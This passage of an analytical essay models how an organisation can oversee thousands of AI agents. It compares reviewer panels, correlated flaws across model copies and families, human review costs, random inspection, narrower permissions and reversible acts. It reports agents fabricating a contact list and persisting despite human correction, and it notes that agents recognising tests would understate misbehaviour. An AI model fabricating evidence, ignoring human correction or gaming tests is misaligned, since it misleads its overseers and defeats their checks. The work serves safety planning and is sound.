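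Random selection also takes less work than having agents check their neighbours' answers directly. When p = 3%, a random panel has 11 members. In the method Lee and colleagues tested, an agent that may have F bad neighbours needs at least F + 1 neighbours in total. If all 300 untrustworthy agents might be neighbours of the same agent, every agent would need at least 301 neighbours, making about 1.5 million links across the workforce.

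### When one flaw affects every copy

Now suppose that all 10,000 agents are copies of one model, and that with probability c a shared flaw makes every copy untrustworthy. Otherwise each is untrustworthy independently with probability p. If the harmful attempt has nothing to do with the flaw, for instance because an outsider planted instructions in the author's files, k reviewers with a veto all approve it with probability

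c + (1 − c)p^k.

However large k is, this can't fall below c, which is the same kind of floor that shared causes put under duplicated machinery.

If the author's own disposition produced the attempt, the floor is much higher, because the attempt is itself evidence of the flaw. The author is untrustworthy with probability c + (1 − c)p, and the author and all k reviewers are untrustworthy with probability c + (1 − c)p^(k+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a harmful attempt passes. With p at 3% and c at one in 1,000, the results are:

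| Reviewers from the same model | Attempt unrelated to the flaw | Attempt from the author's own disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 3.32% |
| 3 | 0.103% | 3.23% |
| 4 | 0.1001% | 3.23% |
| Any number | at least 0.1% | at least 3.23% |

Adding a third reviewer almost halves the risk from an unrelated attempt, but would cut it by a factor of 33 if the reviewers were independent. A third reviewer does almost nothing to reduce the risk from the author's own misalignment. The four reviewers that seemed to meet the target let through about 32,000 harmful acts per million attempts.

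This example may still be too optimistic, because the correlation ρ between any two of its agents is only about 0.03, while the working estimate for copies facing the same situation was 0.4. At 0.4, a single reviewer would be untrustworthy 42% of the time when the author was untrustworthy.

Majority voting doesn't lower the floor, since a shared flaw gives every panel a bad majority. Copies alone would meet the target only if c were well below one in a million, and no developer has released enough models to show that c is that low.

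### What a second model family would buy

Suppose the organisation replaces two of the four reviewers with copies of a model from another developer, which has the same p and c. If the two families' flaws are independent, a harmful attempt by an author from the first family passes about 63 times in a million. This is roughly 500 times less often than with four copies of the author's model, but it still misses the target. Adding two reviewers from a third independent family would cut the rate to about 0.12 in a million, but six reviewers with vetoes would block about 17% of legitimate acts.

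The families may not be independent. Let s be the chance that the second family has a shared flaw when the first one does:

| Chance that the second family is also flawed (s) | Harmful acts approved per million attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 63 |
| 1% | about 350 |
| 10% | about 3,300 |
| 30% | about 9,700 |
| 100% | about 32,000 |

If s were 10%, the gain from the second family would be a factor of ten instead of 500. That is still far more than the organisation could gain by adding any number of copies.

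Nobody has measured s for misconduct, but several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in one family and 0.47 across families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, found 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

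Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. By this measure, given the correlations in *LLMs as a Jury*, any number of repeated answers from one model counts as at most 1.5 independent votes, and any number of models from different families counts as at most 2.1.

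Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on all three datasets. People disagree about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes by the same measure, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models' errors.

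Using a model from a different family doesn't guarantee any improvement. After allowing for differences in ability, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs of models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. A measured difference in errors did help. The arrangement with the lowest error consistency (0.34) improved accuracy by 10 points, and the one with the highest (0.65) by 3, though the study compared only six arrangements. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point is a poor substitute for using a new family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a second version made this way added only 0.11 of an effective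 judge.

An organisation could therefore choose reviewers by giving the candidates the same set of known harmful acts and counting how often each pair misses the same ones. But it would need examples of models with shared flaws to tell an s of 1% from an s of 10%, and such examples are rare.

Reviewers from different model families can also fail together, as Bybit's signers did, because they read the same thing. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitors should be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another family. He worries that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, may make many instances misaligned at once. A monitor from another family protects against this only if it reacts differently to the same material.

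The AI Village, a public experiment, shows that a mixed group of agents can share a false belief. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. One of Anthropic's Claude models then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

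### How the cost of each remedy changes with p

More reviewers are only one way to spend money on oversight. The table gives the daily cost of several remedies in the 10,000-agent example, assuming independence, that nearly all acts are legitimate, and that a person takes five minutes to review an act and works eight hours a day:

| Daily cost | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
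| AI reviews, if any reviewer can veto | 30,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Legitimate acts blocked by those vetoes | 297 | 1,147 | 4,686 | 9,862 |
| AI reviews, if the majority decides | 70,000 | 110,000 | 230,000 | 1,310,000 |
| People needed to review every critical act | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| People needed to review only vetoed acts | 4 | 12 | 49 | 103 |
| Acts to inspect for a 95% chance of finding a bad one | 299 | 99 | 29 | 9 |

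The last row assumes that each act independently has a probability p of being bad and that inspectors recognise the bad ones.

Asking people to review only the vetoed acts spares them much of the work when p is low, but almost none by the time p reaches 30%. It also weakens the panel's protection if people can overrule a veto. If they wrongly do so for 1% of harmful acts, about 1% of harmful attempts will succeed, which is 10,000 times the target. Requiring a person's approval as well as the panel's strengthens the protection. With four copies of one model as reviewers, about 3.2% of an untrustworthy author's harmful attempts pass the panel. If people independently miss 10% of those, 0.32% succeed, about the same as with two reviewers from a second family and an s of 10%.

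Human reviewers may be worth their higher cost because their mistakes differ more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. A measure of how much human reviewers' mistakes overlap with the models' would be more useful.

The number of people needed to review every critical act depends on how many acts count as critical, not on p. Reviewing all 1.25 million daily actions would take about 13,000 people, more than one for each agent. People also tend to stop approving every step as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still supervising the agent, since they interrupted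 it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting an agent is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, but it may come too late to prevent an irreversible act.

Reid and colleagues list a range of controls and leave the choice to each organisation. Several of them reduce or limit the work of human reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible acts, while people review acts that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. The organisation can also set a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. In the example, if p rose from 3% to 10% and the organisation adjusted its panels, the 12 people who reviewed vetoed acts would have only 74 seconds for each one instead of five minutes. A workload limit would prevent this by making the agents wait.

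Random inspection takes less work as p rises. It can't stop the first harmful act, but the organisation can use it to judge how many reviewers it needs. Suppose inspectors give agents 600 test reviews a day, each of an act the inspectors know is harmful. On average they would see six wrong approvals a day if p were 1%, and 18 if it were 3%. If the organisation's rule were to add a fourth reviewer after 12 or more wrong approvals in a day, it would do so on about 2% of days when p was 1% and 95% when p was 3%. Agents that recognised the tests would make p look too low. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar test for human overseers, in which known failures are slipped into their queue to count how many they catch.

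Narrower permissions reduce the number of agents that can attempt a critical act. If 9,000 of the 10,000 agents never need a permission, removing it from them cuts the number of untrustworthy agents with access about tenfold at any p, from 300 to about 30 at p = 3% and from 3,000 to about 300 at p = 30%. Review work doesn't fall if the remaining 1,000 agents carry out the same 10,000 acts. Reid and colleagues recommend considering narrower permissions each time one agent delegates work to another, with a new check at every privileged step, so that access doesn't gradually spread back.

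Making acts reversible reduces both the review work and the harm. Reid and colleagues include saved checkpoints and the authority to roll back among their controls. An organisation could keep deleted files for a month or delay large payments for a day. If this made 90% of the critical acts reversible, panels would need to review only 1,000 a day, and at p = 10% the majority panels' work would fall from 230,000 reviews to 23,000. The organisation would need about the same storage and delays whatever p was. This also works when every copy of the model is untrustworthy, as long as someone notices the damage in time and the agents can't delete the backups or shorten the delay.
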